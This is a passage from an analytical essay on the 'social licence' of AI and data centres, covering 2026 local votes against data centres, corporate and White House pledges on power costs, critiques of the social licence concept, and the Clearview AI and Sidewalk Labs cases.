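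Opinion polls moved the same way. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the share of voters comfortable with a new one in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. In Wisconsin, the share who thought the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 55 to 70 percent in the six months to February 2026. Klaus and MacCarthy report both polls.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local votes in ten US states on 3 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several restrictions there passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters banned such developments and removed the mayor and two city commissioners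 who had backed Meta's plan.

The 41 places are not a random sample of America, since measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organised. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. But opposition was not confined to those places. In an NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The incoming governor of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium, and her defeated opponent had told the state's regulator in September to stop issuing permits. Ruddock cautions that statewide races rarely turn on a single issue.

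### What the companies offered

Microsoft made the first big offer on 13 January 2026. *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists five promises to the places where the company builds: it will pay enough for power that its data centres don't raise local bills, minimise its water use and replenish more than it takes, create jobs for residents, add to the local tax base, and invest in AI education and local programmes. Microsoft also said it would refuse local property tax breaks, according to GeekWire, and its president, Brad Smith, told the outlet that the industry "needs to work in some different ways going forward". Satya Nadella spoke about social permission in Davos a week later.

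The White House followed on 4 March with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to build, bring or buy the new generating capacity they need and pay for all the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the power. The pledge also commits them to hire and train local people and make their backup generators available in emergencies.

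OpenAI added its own National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, dated 5 November, two days after the ballots. The compact starts from the idea that host communities should have a clear say.

Firms' offers only partly address the objections. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres, and opponents could give more than one reason.

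| Objection | Share of opponents naming it | What Microsoft's promises or the pledge offer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on resources | 50% | Less water use, new power supply |
| Quality of life | 22% | Jobs, local tax revenue |
| Noise, pollution and other environmental harm | 16% | Nothing among the main commitments |
| Higher bills or energy costs | 15% | Companies pay for their own power and grid upgrades |
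| Dislike of AI | 14% | AI education |

Of every 100 Americans, 70 oppose data centres, and about 10 of those 70 mention bills. Even if the pledge convinced all 10 to drop their opposition, about 60 would still be opposed. That is the most generous assumption, since some of the 10 have other objections too. These figures also count against Peter Diamandis's view that the objection is economic. Klaus and MacCarthy support the pledge and want it written into law, but they too think that resolving concerns about bills is unlikely to turn opposition into support.

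### Did they keep their promises?

The pledge is voluntary. Trump's (2026) proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, declares that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household costs, but it attaches no penalty. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, called it a "pinky swear". The administration responded to such doubts by collecting more signatures. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* now lists more than 300 organisations, including utilities, developers and state governors, and presents this as protection for 263 million Americans. The longer list includes the parties who set electricity prices, but the pledge is no easier to enforce than it was with seven signatories.

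The pledge has had no obvious benefit for customers' bills. By July, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026, according to Latitude Media. The deals that the White House credited with savings for customers all predated the pledge. For example, the Michigan utility DTE expected $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years from its contract with Google, and promised not to seek another increase until at least 2028 if Google's and Oracle's data centres open. It had also asked for a $500 million increase in 2026.

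None of this proves that the companies are acting in bad faith. Utilities were already spending on their grids before the AI boom, storms and fuel prices also raise costs, and it is difficult to separate one customer's share from another's. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *State utility laws are the primary barrier* that the companies are sincere and that the obstacle is a system in which utilities spread costs over all their customers. In PJM, the regional power market covering 13 states, data centres are the main cause of a sharp rise in payments to keep power stations available. All customers share those payments, so a company that pays for its own power line can still raise its neighbours' bills.

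A few states have binding rules. In November 2025 Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for very large electricity users, which takes effect in January 2027. These customers will have to commit for at least 14 years and pay at least 85 percent of the contracted cost of lines and 60 percent of the contracted cost of generation, even if they never use the power. A data centre that contracted for $100 million a year of each would owe $145 million a year even if it used no power, and the other $55 million could fall on other customers. The rule therefore requires less than the full cost that the companies voluntarily promised to cover, but Virginians can rely on it without having to trust the companies.

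For Microsoft's other promises, most of the evidence comes from Microsoft. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says its AI data centers consume less water*, reports that Nadella said in June that the company's new sites need as little cooling water as a single restaurant. Paullin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia’s Climate Goals*, reports that the company retreated from an important climate promise the same month, during the building boom in Virginia. Clean energy was not among the five promises to communities, so the retreat did not break them, but it reminded those communities that a company that makes a promise on its own can also drop it on its own, as Google did with its principle on weapons.

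### The AI developers and the "crisis of trust"

Companies that develop AI models have a wider problem, because people distrust their products as well as their buildings. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on X that AI had a "crisis of trust" because people believed companies and governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He said an advertisement claiming that AI could cure cancer would strike people as misleading, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

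This is another argument from results, though Amodei admits that the results had not arrived. TechRadar's opinion article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* agrees with his diagnosis. It describes police officers using AI number-plate cameras to track former partners, and automated speeding fines that leave drivers to prove their innocence. People who fear being watched might welcome a cancer cure and still fear being watched.

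By November 2026, Pandey was writing of a "trust collapse" in *AI's four colliding crises*. The four crises were the election results, a run of security incidents that began with OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, falling technology shares, and scandals among executives. They don't all concern the same kind of trust. Shareholders who sell Nvidia doubt that AI spending will pay off, but they may have no objection to AI itself. Pandey cites no survey of public trust before and after these events, so "collapse" describes a bad autumn for the industry better than a measured change in opinion.

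The developers have also tried restraint. In late September, President Trump announced that leading AI chief executives had agreed to a voluntary safety accord. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not meet the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended.

Shelving a finished model should be better evidence of good conduct than publishing a principle, because it costs the company money, as the returns policy does for O'Neill's sock shop. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so the public has to take its word for most of this. People also learn that the company built something it could not safely release, which may worry them more than the decision reassures them.

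*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, warns that releasing a powerful model only to selected companies intensifies concern about a few firms controlling the technology. A developer can thus lose trust whether it releases a model widely or restricts access, unless people have confidence in whoever makes the choice.

### Did any of it change opinion?

There is no good evidence that these offers reduced opposition. The Wisconsin poll was taken a month after Microsoft's promises, but before the pledge. In October, seven months after the pledge, 71 percent of people in Ohio wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell. Meta signed the pledge in March, but Piqua's voters still banned data centres in November. Opposition might have been even stronger without the offers, but nobody has compared similar towns with and without them.

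Advertising did no better. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, spent millions on the elections through a network of groups. One affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where opponents of data centres won all 21 local votes.

In Britain the share of people who thought AI would change lives for the better fell from 32 to 28 percent in the year to January 2026, according to techUK's *Technology companies need to do more to build their social licence* (2026), a guest article about research by the communications consultancy FGS Global. The article advises companies to be specific about benefits, such as by telling people how much sooner they will see a GP. But one participant in the research complained that nobody had asked people how much AI they wanted.

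In the Australian mining experiment, information about governance raised acceptance and information about jobs did not. The offers may have achieved less than the companies hoped because Microsoft's promises and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge are mostly about jobs, money and resources. A researcher could test this cheaply by describing the same data centre to everyone and varying at random whether the operator promises to cover its power costs, signs a contract to do so, or gives residents a vote.

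### Buying acceptance or bargaining for it

Some critics see all this as public relations. Windows Central's *Microsoft claims "Community First" AI data center infrastructure* described the January promises as "corpo-washing" and noted that the replies to Nadella on social media were full of anger and mockery. A harsher complaint is that the companies are buying permission by offering a school or a park to people who would otherwise refuse and may need the money.

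On the opposite view, a social licence consists of bargaining over costs and benefits. In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, written for the World Economic Forum, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes call communities "stakeholders with leverage" and predict that they will approve if they see stable prices, careful use of water and real jobs. Mining companies have always had to offer something, and Carter and colleagues made reciprocity a condition of a licence for using patients' data. When a company's generators disturb people's sleep, it would be strange to call paying them a bribe, and refusing to pay them would be worse.

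The second view seems right about what a licence involves, but most of the offers made in 2026 were not bargains. A company that writes the terms, announces them and can withdraw them has made a gift, however generous. In Indiana, faith groups sought a bargain by asking Microsoft to put 1 percent of its data centre costs into a binding community fund. Months later they had received no reply, Barrientos reports in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs*. For a $1 billion site like Piqua's, 1 percent would be $10 million, or about $500 per resident. A company planning such a site could afford that, so the binding commitment may have been harder to accept than the amount.

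IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, which are close to what the churches wanted. In these agreements, a developer signs enforceable commitments on matters such as pollution, infrastructure and local hiring. IHRB observes that communities often report being consulted without being heard, because companies collect their views but make the decisions alone. It also acknowledges that the agreements depend on the community's bargaining power. A poor county with no lawyer will get less than a rich one, which is a version of the BCG consultants' floor-and-ceiling rule.

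Bargaining also can't win over the 14 percent of opponents who object to AI itself, because they aren't asking for better terms. And developers don't have to bargain if they can win in court. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that by August some were suing over refused projects and had begun to win. A court can order a town to respect a legal licence, but residents will still live next to the site and be able to vote when the company wants to expand.

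The November votes have improved the bargaining position of the towns that held them. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, so it is getting harder for developers to go to another town instead. One measure in Wisconsin went further than a ban or a list of conditions by requiring voters' approval for any development there costing more than $450 million. A company that wants to build a data centre above that threshold must now offer terms that a majority prefers to having no data centre.

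## Who can refuse or withdraw a social licence

The Wisconsin measure turns a social licence into something close to an ordinary licence. The voters grant it, the developer needs it, and it is clear what it covers and how to refuse it. Most social licences are much vaguer, and with AI it is often unclear whether anyone could refuse one.

### Licensing a general-purpose model

The hardest case is a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which a company trains on data it has already collected and then offers worldwide for almost any task.

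| | A mine | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence? | The people who live nearby | Perhaps its users, the people whose writing trained it, or everyone it affects |
| Who holds it? | The mining company | The developer, and every firm that builds a product on the model |
| What does it cover? | Digging at one site | Almost any task |
| On what terms? | Often bargained over, such as jobs and limits on damage | The developer's terms of service, which only users accept |
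| How can people revoke it? | Blockades, protests, lawsuits | Users can leave, and others can lobby or sue |
| What happens then? | The digging can stop | The model keeps what it has learned |

A novelist whose books trained an AI model, an accountant who fears losing her job to it and a student who uses it every night all have a stake in it, and they would probably disagree about whether to accept it. Students cannot give permission on the novelist's behalf, however many of them are content. Muller and colleagues found a similar gap over whose permission counts in definitions of a social licence for health research, although patients were the obvious candidates there.

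The scope of a social licence is also a problem, because someone may be happy for a model to translate menus but horrified when a welfare office uses it to look for fraud. She cannot express both views if she is asked only whether "AI" has a social licence.

Revoking the licence is harder still. Suppose the novelist objects after training. The developer can delete her books from its files, but training has already adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, partly to fit her prose. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her books, which is very expensive. If the developer has published the parameters, it also cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

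Governments can refuse more effectively. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after giving people in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training. But the regulator was using legal powers, and the objections could affect only later training.

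The word "licence" is reasonable when an identifiable group can withhold something from an identifiable deployer, as patients can withhold their records from a research database. It poorly describes the world's attitude to a general-purpose model, because people tolerate, use or dislike such a model but nobody is in a position to license it.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the concept had raised many of these problems before anyone applied it to AI. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) argue that the mining industry adopted the idea in response to opposition, to protect itself and remain viable. They base this on their rereading of a landmark 2002 report, which described an industry that the public distrusted and opponents threatened. They also argue that a company focused on its own risks will care more about what people think of it than about contributing to their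 development.

Executives used the term early on for a danger to their companies, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part is true of some companies. *Comparing reflexive and assertive approaches to social licence and social impact assessment* (Parsons and Luke, 2021) examines two proposals for coal and coal-seam gas mining in Australia and describes an "assertive" approach, in which a company uses data selectively or misleadingly to prove that the community approves.

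An idea with a selfish origin can still change what a company does. In the late 1990s a new chief executive at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel asked for a logging strategy that would improve its "social licence". According to a 1998 newspaper report that Vanclay quotes, the managers looked for a definition, found none and made one up: "meeting social expectations beyond the law". The company then rethought clearcutting (felling every tree in an area), and Greenpeace, a longtime opponent of the company, toasted it with champagne. Vanclay replies to critics that communities grant a social licence and companies cannot claim one for themselves. Parsons and Luke, also replying to critics, think social research can honestly establish whether people approve, but mostly where the researchers are independent and regulators support them. All three concede that companies sometimes misuse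 the idea.

Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, make a more radical criticism. They argue that the concept helps to keep mining and drilling going in unequal, colonial relations, in which companies profit at the expense of Indigenous, Black and brown people in poorer countries. They trace this to assumptions that advocates of the concept rarely state:

1. Communities want economic development, so a dispute must be about their share of the gains and not about whether to dig.
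2. Local governments are too weak to look after people, so companies should deal with communities directly. But communities are too divided to give formal consent.
3. Companies can police themselves, and if nobody resists, they have permission.

Many people who live near mines want the jobs, and Murrey and colleagues accept that communities have mixed views. They object that researchers generalise from the people who want development to everyone else. Their criticism of the second assumption is strong, because if a community is too divided to give or refuse consent, it is hard to see how it could grant a social licence, unless "granting" one means only failing to stop the company. On the third assumption, Vanclay agrees that silence is not permission.

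Murrey and colleagues also argue that researchers with ties to industry built much of the theory. One example is Moffat and Zhang's model of what makes residents accept a mine. According to Murrey and colleagues, a coal-seam gas company provided funding, helped to develop the survey and supplied the database of people to be surveyed. That is a reason to want independent replications, and not proof that the results are wrong. But Murrey and colleagues reviewed only nine key works, and chose some of them because their authors had strong connections to industry. Their review was therefore bound to find such connections and can't show how common they are in the field.

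The criticism applies to AI as well, because much of the advice on AI's social licence comes from consultants, executives and trade bodies. That advice is mostly about the terms on which people will accept AI, and seldom about whether they want it. But AI differs from mining in that developers also took data without asking from people in rich countries, so the divide between those who gain and those who lose doesn't always follow the old colonial one.

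A third group of critics thinks the concept is too vague to guide or bind anyone. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, asks whose acceptance counts, how many people must accept, what to do when a town is split between families who need work and people who want to protect the river, and what should follow when a licence is lost. He replies that fairness and integrity are vague too, and that residents seem to understand "social licence" easily even though scholars can't define it. That is a fair defence of the term as a way to start a conversation, which is how MacMillan Bloedel used it, but a much weaker defence of it as a constraint, because a company can't be held to a licence if nobody can say whether it has one.

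Breakey also describes a minimal version of the idea, in which a company doesn't need to hold a licence and only has to avoid losing it in a way that costs money. This sets a very low standard for a company that rarely deals with the public. Many AI suppliers sell to police forces, hospitals or banks, and most people have never heard of them.

### Does a social licence threaten the rule of law?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that the concept gives objectors too much power. They argue that if an elected government made the law, and a company obeyed it and spent money relying on it, unelected objectors should not be able to stop the company. Breakey takes this seriously. Investors and employees need stable rules. Communities can be badly informed or selfish, a noisy minority can speak for everyone, and nothing obliges opponents to listen to new evidence. New industries are most exposed,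 because people tend to accept whatever they are used to. A council might face protests over an AI system that is more accurate than the crude formula it replaces, which nobody had questioned.

Much depends on how the objectors exert pressure. Opting out of a database, refusing to buy a product, suing and voting are all lawful, and a company has no right to be protected from them. The same is not true of blockades and threats. The argument also assumes that the law is working properly. Breakey points out that companies can capture regulators and that they can afford lawyers more easily than scattered citizens can. The law failed badly in Robodebt, where the government itself broke it for years.

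Perhaps the loss of a social licence should prompt elected politicians to reconsider a practice but should not settle the matter. Breakey argues that representative governments are morally obliged to do at least this much. In the collection that Breakey introduces, the philosopher Tim Dare argues that community acceptance is one consideration among others and cannot settle whether a practice should be allowed. In the same collection, Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which existing law leaves largely unregulated. They propose that campaigners specify which of these weapons have no social licence, to push governments to legislate. Parliaments would still make the rules.

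Objectors also have less power to block projects than some people fear. Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021), in *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, compared 47 published cases from 25 countries, mostly mines. The social licence was under threat, lost or never obtained in 36 of them, but only 12 of those projects were scaled back, delayed or stopped. The other 24 went ahead with minor changes or none. In all but one of the 12, the company had not paid adequate compensation, so companies may be able to pay people instead of changing their projects.

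These figures are rough because one person scored all the cases, researchers are more likely to write about conflicts, and some of the 24 projects may have changed later. Still, they suggest that losing a social licence usually doesn't stop a project. All 31 projects with extensive media coverage had a licence in trouble, while all 11 that kept their licence had little coverage. The coverage may be partly an effect of the trouble, since trouble attracts journalists. But a company could easily conclude that it should stay out of the news, which is a concern for anyone who wants companies to be open.

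### Clearview AI

The Clearview AI case shows which kinds of refusal work. The company's software searches the public internet for faces and turns each one into a set of numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software returns the closest matching pictures and related data. The people pictured never gave permission, and many have since tried to refuse it.

The social media platforms were the first to demand that Clearview stop copying images from their sites. When they did so in 2020, it already had more than 3 billion. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, an article on a Czech news site, now puts the figure at 60 billion in its headline. The platforms had no practical way to get the copied images back.

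Regulators then fined Clearview £7.5 million in Britain, €20 million in France and €30.5 million in the Netherlands. The British regulator, which imposed its fine in May 2022, also ordered the company to change its practices. Clearview denies that these regulators have authority over an American company, and Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023) reported that it had refused to pay the French fine.

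The British case has lasted more than four years. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed that decision, holding that the law on monitoring people's behaviour can cover a company that automatically collects and sorts data for others to use later, even if no human at the company is watching anyone. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Even if the regulator wins, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview argued that an order to delete data could end its business. If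 so, such an order would be a much stronger sanction than a fine.

People in America sued Clearview, and a 2025 settlement would have given them a 23 percent stake in the company, payable if it went public or was liquidated. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* cites an estimate that the stake was worth $51.75 million, which values the company at about $225 million. The remedy was strange because people who objected to the database would have gained most if the business thrived. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, and Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* quotes the court calling the benefits "meager".

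Refusal worked best against Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its police for using the software. Clearview stopped serving Canada in July 2020, after a class action began and while regulators were investigating, and it does not offer its service to police in the European Union or Britain. Police forces can't ignore their national regulators, whereas Clearview could ignore a French fine. But Europeans' faces can still be in the database, where American police can search them. In July 2026, Techdirt's *Clearview stories* listed the company as a supplier to ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. So people in Canada and Europe have managed to refuse the sale of the software in their own countries, but not the use of their photographs elsewhere.

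### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was in a weaker position because it needed land. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a development agency set up by three levels of government, chose the company to plan a new district on a 12-acre site called Quayside. The plans included heated pavements, timber towers and sensors that would collect data about how people used the streets.

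Residents and technologists soon objected, mainly to the data collection. In October 2018 Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser because Sidewalk Labs would not guarantee that every company involved would remove identifying details from data as it was collected. A campaign called #BlockSidewalk began in early 2019, after the press revealed that the company wanted a much larger area and a share of the city's future revenue from it. The company's full plan, published that June, covered 190 acres. That October, Waterfront Toronto limited the project to the original 12 acres, and the company gave up its proposal for a new trust to govern the data.

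Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, weeks before the agency was due to take its final vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said the "unprecedented economic uncertainty" of the pandemic had made the 12-acre project too difficult to finance without giving up core parts of the plan. Many campaigners claimed victory.

Both explanations could be partly true. The pandemic explains the timing well, since few people wanted to invest in city-centre property that spring. But the campaign had helped to shrink the project to a size that, by Doctoroff's own account, was no longer financially viable. A company also has an obvious reason to blame the economy for a defeat by its critics. Nobody can say whether the project would have survived the pandemic or the campaign alone. The objectors clearly had leverage, because Sidewalk Labs wanted public land, and the agency that controlled it answered to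 politicians whom the people of Toronto could vote out. Clearview, by contrast, could copy the photographs without anyone's approval.

### Using what you distrust

In both cases the objectors were mostly not the company's customers. A harder problem for the idea of a social licence is that people distrust AI and use it anyway. The usual argument for good conduct assumes that deployers need tolerance that the law cannot secure. But among employees in Gillespie and colleagues' surveys, use rose while trust fell, so perhaps deployers don't need that tolerance.

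People may use an AI system they do not support because they have no alternative. This is plainly true of claimants whose benefits office uses an algorithm, and partly true of a student who uses an AI tutor at 2 AM because no human tutor is awake. If this is the main reason, we would expect people to leave when a better option appears, and a deployer with many users may have very few supporters.

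Another possible explanation for why distrustful people use AI is that their employers make the choice. An office worker may find AI built into the software she has to use, or worry that colleagues who use it will outpace her. The rise in use at work fits this explanation, but the figure doesn't separate people who were told to use AI from those who wanted to. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about their AI use at work and at home. If employers are responsible, distrustful people should use AI much less at home than at work.

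The third explanation is that people benefit from AI individually but worry about its effects on everyone. Suppose a million people each gain €10 a year from using a chatbot, and each person's use costs everyone in the group €0.00002 through lost jobs, higher bills or more fake news. Each person uses it because the €10 gain far exceeds the €0.00002 that their own use costs them. But if everybody does the same, each person bears a cost of 1,000,000 × €0.00002 = €20 and ends up €10 worse off. It is therefore rational for each of them to use the chatbot and also to vote for limits on it.

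The numbers are invented, and the real costs may be much smaller than the benefits. But the example shows a problem with the claim that behaviour reveals what the public really thinks and surveys only record grumbling. Using a chatbot shows only that someone prefers having it to going without *while everyone else has it*, and she may not be glad it exists. This would also explain how people can, without contradicting themselves, use AI every week, tell pollsters they want it regulated and vote against a data centre.

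The three explanations probably hold for different people, and there is no good estimate of how many each one fits. Whichever applies, the premise that deployers need public tolerance is too broad. A deployer needs the cooperation of whoever controls something it can't do without, such as new medical records, a building site, a contract or a vote in parliament. Where the public controls no such thing, as with photographs already copied from the internet, a deployer can keep operating for a long time even if people hate it.

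The same explanations also suggest that high usage protects a company less than it might think. Customers who stay because they have no choice, or because everyone else uses the product, have little reason to defend the company when a regulator proposes restricting it, and some may be asking for the restriction.
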